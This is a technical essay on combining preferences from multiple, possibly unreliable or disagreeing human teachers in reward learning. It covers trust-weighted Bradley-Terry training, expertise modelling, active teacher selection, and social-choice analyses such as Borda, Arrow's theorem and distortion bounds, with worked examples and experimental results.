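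The reward update is a Bradley–Terry step with the trust values held constant. Two adjustments make it work in practice. The first divides all the trust values by the largest absolute value, so that they lie between −1 and 1. The second gives each teacher's loss an extra weight proportional to the absolute value of their trust. With this weight, a teacher with a trust of 0.1 moves the scores a hundredth as much as a fully trusted teacher would with an equally surprising answer, rather than a tenth as much. A teacher with a trust of −0.9 still has most of a fully trusted teacher's influence, but in the opposite direction.

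This approach judges teachers by how well they fit the current reward, which is itself learned from the teachers, so the starting point matters a great deal. TriTrust-PBRL begins with every score at zero and every teacher equally trusted. Its first reward update is therefore ordinary pooled training, and whichever side has more teachers determines the update's direction. Teachers who agree with that direction then gain trust, which strengthens it.

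### The data cannot settle which way is up

Suppose three teachers pick A over B 88% of the time and a fourth picks it 12% of the time. One explanation is that A is 2 points better and the fourth teacher has a trust of −1. Another is that B is 2 points better, the fourth teacher is the only reliable one, and the other three are reversed. Both explanations predict the same choices, here and on every other comparison. The proof takes one line:

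(−α_k) · ((−r(A)) − (−r(B))) = α_k · (r(A) − r(B))

Reversing the reward and every trust value leaves the probability of every answer unchanged, so we can't distinguish the original values from the reversed ones, however much data we collect. Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror-image teacher is an example of the same problem with only one teacher.

Hosseini and colleagues also prove how far the teachers' choices determine the rewards and trust values. Their theorem requires the comparisons to link all the recordings into one connected network. The teachers must also form a connected network, in which two teachers are linked if they both judged the same pair of recordings and those recordings differ in reward. Under these conditions, any two sets of rewards and trust values that predict the same choices differ only by a constant added to all the rewards and a factor that multiplies the rewards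 and divides the trust values. The constant has no effect on choices. Setting the largest trust value to 1 fixes the size of the factor but not its sign.

The theorem requires teachers to be linked, directly or indirectly, by shared pairs. Without that link, it may be impossible to tell whether a teacher has strong opinions about small differences or weak opinions about large ones. In the robot experiments no two teachers judged the same pair, so the theorem doesn't cover those experiments. A single neural network scores every recording, which connects the teachers' answers in practice but doesn't guarantee that the theorem's result holds.

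The direction has to come from an assumption, in this case that reliable teachers outnumber opposed ones. Luo and colleagues, who weight comparisons separately, similarly assume that most comparisons are reliable. A developer could instead use outside knowledge. In principle, a single comparison with a known answer would rule out the reversed explanation, though it would be wise to have more when estimates are noisy. Hosseini and colleagues leave such comparisons to future work, which is a pity because they would be easy to add.

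### How far a reliable majority goes

To test the method where the right answer is known, Hosseini and colleagues first left out the robots. They generated 500 artificial recordings with a known true reward, and simulated teachers who each compared 256 pairs. They counted a run as correct if the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one, and repeated each set-up 200 times:

| Simulated teachers | Correct when scores start at zero | Correct when scores start large and random |
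|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 opposed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 opposed | 0% | 62.5% |

When one teacher was reliable and three were consistently wrong, the method learned the reverse of the true reward almost every time and then treated the only reliable teacher as unreliable.

The last column shows that the method can fail even with a reliable majority. If the scores start out large and random, the first updates raise trust in whichever teachers happen to agree with them, and that early advantage can become permanent. Smaller starting values did little harm. With a reliable majority, the method stayed at least 92% correct when the typical starting gap was 0.5 or less, which is about what a neural network has by default.

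They then tried all 66 possible mixtures of ten reliable, random and opposed teachers. When reliable teachers outnumbered opposed ones, about 99% of runs were correct. When the two groups were equal, the result was close to chance, and when opposed teachers outnumbered reliable ones, the reward reversed. Random teachers made little difference, so a "majority" here means more reliable teachers than opposed ones, even if the reliable ones are well under half of the total. The method also handled partial opposition, giving a less negative trust to a teacher who was consistently but weakly opposed and a trust of about zero to one who reversed half of their answers at random.

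The robot experiments used four teachers, three reliable and one opposed, and the results are averages over ten runs of each method. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a target. TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a policy trained on the true reward. RIME, which filters out suspicious comparisons, succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL, and plain PEBBLE almost never succeeded. In a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800, and no competing method scored above 570. The gaps narrowed when a random teacher replaced the opposed one, as you would expect if most of TriTrust-PBRL's advantage comes from reversing the opposed teacher's answers.

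Hosseini and colleagues tested that idea more directly on a walking task with five teachers. With two reliable and three random teachers, the robot scored 263 after 500 comparisons. Replacing one of the random teachers with an opposed one raised the score to 533, since the learner then had three informative teachers instead of two. The same swap helped in three of the four mixtures where it was possible, but the benefit had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. Each figure comes from only five runs.

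All of the teachers were simulated by programs that chose according to the formula TriTrust-PBRL assumes, with a true trust of 1, 0 or −1. On the walking task, the full method held at around 950, while a version with a Crowd-BT-style formula levelled off at about 850 and later fell to about 700. The comparison might have favoured the Crowd-BT-style formula if the teachers had been people who misclick at a steady rate. It is also unclear how many human teachers consistently oppose what a developer wants. The contractor who told 404 Media about deliberately picking the worst response did so only some of the time. Someone who misreports to gain influence could also adapt to the trust values, which these programs did not do.

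### Reversing someone who simply disagrees

Dissenters are probably more likely to have different tastes than to be consistently wrong. Suppose three teachers like detailed answers and a fourth likes brief ones. A majority vote would only ignore the fourth teacher, whereas signed trust treats each of their choices as evidence for the response they rejected. If only the fourth teacher compares two explanations of a tax form and chooses the shorter one, the longer one's score rises.

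Hosseini and colleagues warn that negative trust is appropriate only when teachers share an underlying objective, and that reversing a dissenter's feedback could override valid preferences where values legitimately differ. Their experiments couldn't reveal this problem because every simulated teacher served, ignored or opposed a single true reward.

Filtering out unusual teachers has a similar fault, because it can remove honest people who disagree. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) examined common methods for removing spammers from labelling projects. On subjective questions, spammers often answered less randomly than honest annotators, for example by always answering "No". Many of the methods were about equally good at identifying spammers, but some were far more likely than others to remove honest dissenters. With most methods, removing more annotators reduced the variety of opinion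 without catching spammers any more accurately.

A single trust value also describes most people poorly. The teacher who likes brief answers may agree with everyone else about arithmetic, cruelty and whether the code runs. Their trust value would depend on how often length happened to decide their comparisons. If it were negative, the learner would reverse their judgments about arithmetic too.

### Expertise that depends on the question

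An obvious refinement is to let trust vary by subject. *Modeling Annotator Expertise*, from 2010, already did this for ordinary labelling, on the grounds that annotators may know about different kinds of data. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, brought the idea to learning from comparisons. Their formula replaces the teacher's single number with a function of the two options:

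P(teacher k picks A over B) = σ(β_k(A, B) · (r(A) − r(B)))

β_k(A, B) is high when both options lie within the teacher's speciality, and it falls along a bell curve as they move away from it. Some comparisons fall between specialities, so no teacher judges them well. For example, one answer to a question about a patient's right to refuse treatment might be stronger on the medicine and another stronger on the law. A doctor might judge the medicine well and a lawyer the law, but both might be poor judges of which answer is better overall.

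Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested this with PEBBLE, four simulated specialists and two control tasks. They compared sending each question to a random teacher with sending it to the one with the highest β. They also tried choosing questions differently. The standard approach prefers pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree. An alternative prefers pairs of similar recordings, which are less likely to straddle two specialities, and a hybrid combines both. The scores are averages of five runs, with standard deviations:

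| Teacher | Choice of pairs | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert | Similarity | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert | Hybrid | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

The improvement in walking is far too large to be luck. The improvement in balancing is less certain, because with five runs and a wide spread it is only about 1.7 standard errors. Similar pairs may have done worse at balancing because some were too similar for the reward model to learn anything from them.

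However, the algorithm was given the specialists' β functions, so the experiment measures what a developer would gain from already knowing who is good at what. Daniels-Koch and Freedman say such knowledge won't be available with real people, and report that their first attempts to estimate expertise were difficult.

Czempin and colleagues did learn expertise from the comparisons in 2025, as Hosseini and colleagues describe. They trained a neural reward model on a fixed dataset together with a coefficient for each annotator:

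P(annotator k picks A over B in situation s) = σ(β_k(s) · (r(s, A) − r(s, B))), with β_k(s) ≥ 0

The coefficient can't be negative, which rules out the reversed explanation. This settles the direction by assuming that no annotator is opposed. Czempin and colleagues also used some outside evidence, a small trusted set of comparisons, to decide which version of the trained model to keep.

Letting β vary by situation creates another ambiguity, because teachers only compare responses to the same prompt. If everyone is close to 50–50 on chemistry questions, they may know little chemistry, or the answers may be about equally good. Halving every teacher's β on chemistry and doubling all the score gaps between chemistry answers predicts the same choices. The learner can tell from the data that one teacher is three times as sensitive as another on a subject, but not how good either is. If β could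 also be negative, the learner could reverse the scores for chemistry alone, and reliable teachers would have to outnumber opposed ones in each subject. A reward model that shares what it learns across subjects will limit this freedom somewhat, but it is hard to say by how much.

Plain training is most misleading in the subjects where teachers are weak. In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan argue that unreliable annotators cause much of the excessive weight that reward models give to length and agreement. They propose adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how closely an annotator's judgement is likely to match what the annotator values. Where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the reward models trained this way gave more weight to factuality than those trained with existing methods. The later version of the method, reliability-aware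 preference learning, estimates how reliable each judgement is and uses that estimate to weight the reward model's training.

The scaled formula shows why an adjustment like this can help. If a share p of teachers pick A and their reliability on that comparison is β, the best-fitting gap is ln(p / (1 − p)) / β. Anyone can see which answer is longer, so suppose β is 1 for length. Suppose it is only 0.2 for facts that are hard to check:

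| What distinguishes A | Share who pick A | Gap in plain training | β | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is longer | 60% | 0.41 | 1 | 0.41 |
| A is correct, B is wrong | 60% | 0.41 | 0.2 | 2.03 |
| A is correct, B is wrong but persuasive | 45% | −0.20 | 0.2 | −1.00 |

Plain training gives equal weight to length and correctness because teachers favor them equally often. The adjusted formula counts correctness five times as much, because a slight preference among people who can barely tell two answers apart implies a large difference between them. But if a persuasive falsehood wins over slightly more than half of the teachers, as in the last row, the same adjustment makes the error five times larger. The adjustment only helps where teachers do at least slightly better than chance. The result also depends heavily on β, which can't be determined from the votes alone.

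*When Human Preferences Flip* partly addresses the persuasive case. It separates what a person intends from outside influences that can flip the recorded answer, and predicts the chance of a flip for each comparison from that comparison's features. A learner could then discount or even reverse a teacher's answers only on the kind of question that misleads people, and still use the teacher's other answers, but someone would have to know which features mislead people.

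### Choosing whom to ask

If teachers differ in skill and price, a learner can decide whom to ask and whether asking is worthwhile, as well as how to weight the answers. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues chose, for each question, the teacher whose answer they expected to reduce the learner's error most. Their method looked only one question ahead and ignored cost.

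*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) turns the choice into a decision problem called a hidden utility bandit. At each step the system either acts or asks a teacher to compare two items. If it acts, it gets an item and benefits from it, but can't see by how much. If it asks, it learns something about the items' values, but pays the teacher's fee and can't act in that step. The system aims to maximize total benefit minus fees, with later steps counting for somewhat less.

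Their first example is a system that recommends conferences to a PhD student. It doesn't know how relevant each type of paper is, but can ask professors. Suppose the true values are 8 for application papers, 5 for benchmark papers and 1 for theory. A conference with 80% application papers and 20% theory is then worth 6.6 a day, and one with 20% application and 80% benchmark papers is worth 5.6. If application papers were worth 6, the figures would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The order of the three types is the same in both cases, so the system has to learn how much better application papers are.

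Now suppose the system thinks the values 8 and 6 are equally likely. Recommending the first conference every day earns 5.8 on average. Knowing the true value would raise this to 5.9, because the system could switch conferences when necessary. Asking a question means losing a day's reading, so the system should ask only if more than 59 days remain, even if the answer would reveal the true value with certainty.

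The professors in the example have reliabilities of 0, 0.01 and 50, and the most reliable isn't always the most useful. This table gives the chance that each prefers an application paper to a benchmark paper, with a fourth professor added for comparison:

| Professor's reliability | If application papers are worth 8 | If they are worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 50.75% | 50.25% |
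| 0.5 (added) | 82% | 62% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% |

The best professor gives the same answer whether the difference is small or large, so their answers show the order of the options but not the size of the difference. A noisier professor makes more mistakes when the difference is small, so the size can be inferred from how often they make mistakes. Freedman and colleagues therefore criticize the rule of always asking the most expert teacher, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman had used.

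The point is correct, but the paper's own example barely supports it. The professor with a reliability of 0.01 would have to give roughly 40,000 answers before 50.75% could be told from 50.25% with any confidence, and the experiments lasted 1,000 steps. The added professor would have to give about 20. The argument also assumes that mistakes become rarer as the difference between the options grows. A teacher who errs one time in five however large the difference is, as in Crowd-BT, reveals nothing about its size.

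Active teacher selection solves the decision problem by keeping a probability for each possible set of values and outcomes, simulating many futures from those probabilities, and taking the action that does best on average. Freedman and colleagues tested it on 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of each. It earned the highest average reward and learned the most accurate values. Simpler methods, which explored for a fixed 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning, also usually found the best conference, but wasted more days on questions. A version that chose when to ask but had the professor picked at random did much worse, and typically failed to identify the best conference.

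The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the simpler methods always asked the professor with a reliability of 0.01, who prefers the better type of paper less than 52% of the time even when the difference is at its largest. A stronger test would have let them ask the best professor.

A second experiment treated COVID-19 tests as the teachers and vaccines as the actions. In order of increasing accuracy, the tests were a symptom survey at $1.20, an antigen test at $42 and a laboratory PCR test at $62. Active teacher selection found the better of two vaccines with few tests. The fixed methods also found it but ran far more tests. A method that gave out vaccines (or none) at random and never tested didn't learn which vaccine was better. During the trial, however, it scored slightly higher than active teacher selection on the measure that active teacher selection is designed to maximize.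 The case for active teacher selection therefore depends on also valuing what it learns after the trial ends.

Prices played little part in that experiment. After Freedman and colleagues converted dollars into the units of benefit, a PCR test cost 0.31 and a survey 0.006, while treating one more patient was worth between 5 and 7.5. Each test also used up a turn, which mattered far more than its price and was the same for all three. Projects that pay specialists many times what they pay crowdworkers would be a much stronger test of the trade-off between price and accuracy.

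The method also requires each teacher's reliability, which Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate by asking several teachers about the same pair. A teacher's reliability is proportional to the log-odds that they pick the better item, so one who picks it 90% of the time is 5.4 times as reliable as one who picks it 60% of the time. This calculation requires knowing which item is better, the same outside knowledge that would determine the direction in TriTrust-PBRL.

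Active teacher selection is still far from usable on language models. It goes through explicit lists of possible values, which is impractical for a reward model with billions of parameters, and it assumes that all teachers want the same thing. Freedman and colleagues also worry that estimated reliability could correlate with education, seniority or cultural background, so that the system would seldom consult some groups. They suggest auditing the estimates and limiting how unevenly the system distributes questions. Without such limits, an early mistake about a teacher's reliability could persist, because the system might collect too few answers from that teacher to correct it.

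## What happens to disagreement when all answers are pooled

Reliability weights make sense when careful teachers would agree. But teachers can all answer carefully and honestly and still want different things. Pooled training gives each response a single score, so it has to resolve these disagreements. In the ideal case, it does so by a voting rule called the Borda count, even if the developer didn't choose that rule or know about it.

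### Bradley–Terry training as a vote

A response's Borda score is the average share of teachers who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative:

Borda(y) = average over z of P(y ≻ z)

Here P(y ≻ z) is the share of teachers who prefer y to z, and z is drawn uniformly from all the responses to the same prompt. For the proof, it helps to let z be y itself and count that comparison as a tie. Leaving that comparison out changes the scores but not their order.

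Now suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons of every pair, and the reward model can give each response any score without affecting the others. Bradley–Terry training then ranks the responses exactly by their Borda scores. The proof is short. At the lowest point of the loss, a tiny change in any one score makes no difference. The slope of the loss with respect to r(y) is proportional to the average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z), so this average must be zero:

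Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side depends on y only through r(y), and it increases with r(y). Ranking responses by reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. Training gets every response's average win rate right, but it can still get individual pairs badly wrong.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by Ernst Zermelo, and note that Bradley and Terry were among those who rediscovered it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated the result for RLHF. The order also carries over to the policy, since ideal fine-tuning multiplies a response's probability by a larger factor the higher its Borda score.

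### How a paraphrase changes the winner

Suppose 60% of teachers rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. C is a slightly worse paraphrase of B. The table shows how often each response wins:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Most teachers prefer A to either B or C, but B has the highest Borda score. If the developer deletes C, A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4.

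The fitted Bradley–Terry scores put B about 0.31 above A, which implies that 58% of teachers prefer B to A, but only 40% do. Fine-tuning then enlarges the error. If the starting model produces all three responses equally often and τ is 0.1, the ideal policy produces B about 95% of the time.

B gains so much from C because a comparison records only which response is better. Every teacher who notices the flaw in C gives B a full win, however small the flaw is. In this example, B overtakes A once it wins more than 80% of its comparisons with C.

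Adding a copy of one response can also change which of two others ranks higher. Suppose response A beats both B and D by 60 to 40, and B beats D by 75 to 25. A's average win rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.575. If the developer adds a second version of D that teachers can't tell from the first, A's average stays at 0.6 but B's rises to 0.633, which puts B ahead.

Language models make this problem likely because they tend to give a few answers in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions of each answer depends on how the developer sampled and filtered responses as much as on what people prefer. Exact duplicates are often easy to remove, but paraphrases are harder.

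Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang. It places the responses in a space where similar ones lie close together, draws random points in that space, and gives each response a weight equal to the share of points nearest to it. Near-copies share one region, so each gets a small weight. The loss then multiplies each comparison by the weights of the two responses compared. If the two versions of D each get half of D's original weight, A wins again.

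The repair helps less in the A, B, C example. If B and C each get half as much weight as A, B must win more than 90% of its comparisons with C to come first, instead of more than 80%. B wins all of them, so it still comes first. The mathematical guarantee assumes that a small change to a response changes the vote shares only slightly, so it doesn't cover a near-copy that everyone rejects. The weights also depend on someone's decision about what counts as similar.

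Taking a majority vote on each pair before training replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule. Every share in the Borda formula becomes 1 or 0, so a response's score is the fraction of alternatives that it beats by majority. In the three-response example, the Copeland rule picks A.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a teacher's answer but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the teacher is, which instructions they followed, and random lapses of judgement. Training on pooled answers averages over all of this.

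In one example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Suppose reading about the grant lowers the chatbot's usefulness by 1 point for 80% of students and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. Mentioning the grant then raises average usefulness by 3.2 points, but it would lose a vote among the students by 80 to 20.

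Each teacher contributes to a response's Borda score the share of alternatives that the teacher likes less. If a teacher prefers a response to nine alternatives in ten, the teacher contributes 0.9, whether the response is slightly better than them or gets somebody into college. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order matches the order of average usefulness if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response. The two orders can differ when some responses divide people much more than others.

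An experiment tested this in an artificial setting where each option is a number between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its own number to every teacher. An option of 0.8 or more is worth twice its number to half of the teachers and nothing to the other half. The average value across teachers therefore rises steadily with the option's number, but the Borda score falls from 0.9 just below 0.8 to 0.45 just above it. The scores from ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda scores.

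Siththaranjan and colleagues ran their main experiment on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset. Crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves together gets no information about which criterion a worker was using. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They also measured how well each model predicted which answers to harmless prompts people found more helpful.

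They compared ordinary training with their own method, distributional preference learning, which estimates a spread of possible scores for each response. One version describes the spread with a mean and variance, and the other assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. A cautious variant scores each response by the bottom 1% of its spread, so a response that one group of teachers might hate gets a low score.

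| Training data | Method | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Ordinary | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Ordinary | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Fixed scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Fixed scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

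The caution made the reward models safer. Estimating a spread without it left both versions doing worse on jailbreaks than ordinary training. The spread did help detect the mixture of instructions. In the mean-and-variance version, the response itself explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined.

A developer who knew which instructions each worker had followed could train two separate reward models. The method is more useful when nobody recorded the difference, for example because teachers interpreted the same instructions differently. This 2023 experiment also didn't train a chatbot on these scores, so it doesn't show how one would have behaved.

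### When a unanimous preference loses

If every response can have its own score and every teacher prefers one response to another, pooled training ranks the preferred one at least as high. Real reward models compute all their scores from shared weights. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that this guarantee fails for linear reward models, which multiply each feature of a response by a learned weight and add up the results. Their proof applies to the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide range of similar ones.

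Suppose a reward model uses only two features, length and warmth. For 60% of teachers, every hundred words adds one point of satisfaction and every unit of warmth adds half a point. The other 40% lose a point for every hundred words and don't care about warmth. They all compare four responses:

| Response | Words | Warmth | Rank for the 60% | Rank for the 40% | Learned rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
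| Long | 600 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Medium | 400 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Short | 100 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Short, edited | 99 | 4.03 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Everyone prefers the edited short response to the original, because it is one word shorter and slightly warmer. But the weights that best fit all the votes are about 0.10 per hundred words and 0.002 per unit of warmth, which put the edited version last. The reward model would rank the two correctly with either group's own weights. The pooled fit ranks them wrongly because they are so alike that the error adds almost nothing to the loss, and the fit depends mostly on the large differences in length that teachers disagree about.

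In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) compare this to a limited budget. When teachers disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction increases the loss, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Common comparisons and large differences then have the most influence on how training sets those weights. They also show that even a single teacher's preference can lose in this way if the developer caps the size of the weights.

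Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward model doesn't, in general, solve the problem. The failure can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree. It can also occur with neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, under a suitable limit on their weights. They conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

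In these proofs, the responses are chosen after the reward model is fixed. The example for polynomials of degree 2 needs 8 carefully placed responses, and the one for degree 10 needs 112. The proofs therefore show that no fixed model of these types avoids the problem on every dataset, but they don't show that the problem is common on ordinary data.

The choice of comparisons can also prevent the failure. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward model respects every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions of difference between responses evenly and all the differences are the same size. Covering the directions evenly is not enough if the sizes vary. A developer can easily rescale the differences to the same size, but covering all directions evenly might require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Ge and colleagues show that any linear rule that uses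 only the majority's choices can also overrule a unanimous preference, so switching to majority labels doesn't prevent the failure.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured how often this happens with real people. They used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator for group discussions, in which each member of a five-person group ranked four AI-written statements. They sampled 500 groups and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry model to features from a standard text-embedding model. The fitted model reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. A method they designed to avoid such reversals reversed 0.44% and 1.72%, respectively.

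Judging by the figures, about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous. If people had ranked at random, only one in 16 would have been, so most of this agreement was probably real. The 22.71% is harder to interpret, because a Borda count can overrule a majority even when it works as intended. Nasipuri and colleagues also counted errors on the same rankings they used for fitting, and they kept the text features fixed. Many developers train the features along with the scores, which might reduce the number of reversals.

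Better features don't remove the disagreement. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider three responses where two thirds of teachers prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. The gaps between scores around this cycle must add up to zero, but to match the votes they would have to add up to 3 ln 2, about 2.08. A reward model with crude features may treat two of the responses as identical and miss the cycle. Better features let it distinguish all three, but no set of scores matches the votes.

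Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's avoidable loss into loss from information that its features discard and loss from disagreement that no score can represent. On ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, richer features reduced the first kind of loss and increased the second, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, extra detail could not increase the total, because the reward model could ignore it. In the three-response example, the best possible total is the same with or without the extra detail. The rise in total loss in their experiments therefore probably comes from imperfect fitting rather than the tradeoff they describe, and is a weak reason to prefer crude features.

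### How much people care

Pooled votes don't show how strongly teachers prefer one answer to another. Suppose 60% of votes favour A over B. This could happen if every teacher values A 0.41 points more than B and picks it 60% of the time. It could also happen if 80% of teachers value A 1.1 points more and pick it 75% of the time, while the other 20% value B 10 points more and almost never pick A. In the second case, B is better by 1.1 points on average.

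Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of options by average utility from pooled comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them. Collecting different data might solve this problem. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons from each teacher are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population. The time people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

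*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average satisfaction can be lost because this information is missing. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average satisfaction the rule achieves. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and teachers choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap in satisfaction multiplied by a number η. The larger η is, the more closely choices follow satisfaction. When η is 4.6, a teacher picks the best possible response over the worst possible one 99% of the time.

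Suppose η is 4.6 and 1% of teachers are completely satisfied by B and get nothing from A. The other 99% get a satisfaction of 0.0043 from A and none from B. Their preference is so weak that they pick A only 50.5% of the time, which makes the total vote a tie. B provides 2.34 times as much average satisfaction as A, but one more vote for A would make pooled training choose A.

People's random choices actually help here, because those who barely care almost cancel each other out. If everyone always picked the response they liked better, A would win 99% of the votes. This is why the possible loss grows with η. Halpern and colleagues give these bounds, where "about" refers to large values of η:

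| Rule | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Any rule that uses one comparison per teacher | at least about η/2 |
| Best known rule | about η/2 |
| Pooled training with no KL penalty | at least about η, at most a constant times η² |

When η is 4.6, the best known rule, Nash learning from human feedback, has a guaranteed distortion of about 2.34, so it always achieves at least 43% of the best possible average. When η is large, the distortion of pooled training can be about twice as high as that rule's, and perhaps much higher, because its lower and upper bounds are far apart. Gölz and colleagues call its exact distortion a pressing open question, especially when developers draw the compared responses from the starting model, as is common.

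A large ratio does not always mean a large loss. In the example with the 1%, average satisfaction is 0.010 for B and 0.0043 for A, so choosing A over B lowers it by less than one hundredth of the scale. The Pell Grant example is more worrying because the outvoted students have a lot at stake.

### The case for Borda

Some of what Borda does is desirable because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, it favours broadly acceptable responses over those with narrower but stronger support. Suppose C in the earlier example were a different answer rather than a paraphrase of B. B would still be everyone's first or second choice, while A would be the last choice of 40% of teachers. B then looks like a sensible compromise, even though most teachers prefer A. The votes are the same in both cases, so whether Borda has found a compromise or rewarded B for having a bad paraphrase depends on the content of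 the responses.

Halpern and colleagues also describe the Borda winner as a response that no group of teachers strongly objects to, but the low-income students in the Pell Grant example would object very strongly. Critics of Borda have the opposite worry, that it favours bland, broadly acceptable answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Blandness would be a problem for a chatbot that writes poems, but probably not for one that answers medical questions.

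Ignoring intensity also offers some protection against extreme preferences. A rule that maximized average satisfaction could let a few people with such preferences decide for everybody else, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous. Under Borda, each person can add at most one win to a response's record in any comparison, however strongly they feel.

Pooled training can give each teacher a proportional say. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows this for people whose satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features and who answer without mistakes. If the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, each person gets on average what they would get if a randomly chosen teacher decided every question, so a group that makes up 20% of the teachers would get its way 20%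 of the time.

This result holds only if the model chooses between responses with the probabilities its scores imply. Developers usually optimize much harder than that, and when τ is small, the minority's share of the decisions almost disappears.

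## Other rules for combining conflicting teachers

Pooled training follows the Borda count even if nobody chose that rule. Developers could deliberately choose one of several other rules that researchers have proposed. All of them have faults, and Arrow's 1951 theorem shows why some are unavoidable.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn individual rankings into one collective ranking. He set four conditions:

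- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking compares every pair of options and contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, A ranks above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, wherever they put C. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that with at least three options and a finite number of people, only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. In a dictatorship, one person's strict preferences become the group's, whatever everyone else wants.

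A reward model's scores always produce a complete ranking without cycles, so a model that no single teacher controls must violate one of the other conditions. In the ideal case, pooled training violates independence, so deleting a paraphrase could reverse the order of two other responses.

Arrow's theorem still allows many ways to combine conflicting preferences. With only two responses, a majority vote meets every condition. With more, a rule may work well on the rankings people actually hold, even if it fails on others. The rules Arrow considered ignore how strongly people prefer one response to another. If a developer could measure satisfaction on a scale that meant the same for everyone, ranking responses by average satisfaction would respect both unanimity and independence. A policy also doesn't strictly need a collective ranking, because it can produce several responses with different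 probabilities.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, drew a stronger conclusion. Mishra argued that no unique voting rule lets teachers align a model while treating everyone equally, and that RLHF cannot align one model with everybody. But many rules treat all teachers equally, including Borda, and they give up something else instead. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, take the general lesson to be that a rule must relax independence, which leaves many usable methods. Their example has 23 voters:

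| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Borda puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first-place votes, elects A. Ranked pairs, which breaks a cycle of majorities by ignoring the narrowest one, elects B. Because the winner depends on the rule, a developer can't justify an outcome just by pointing out that people voted on it.

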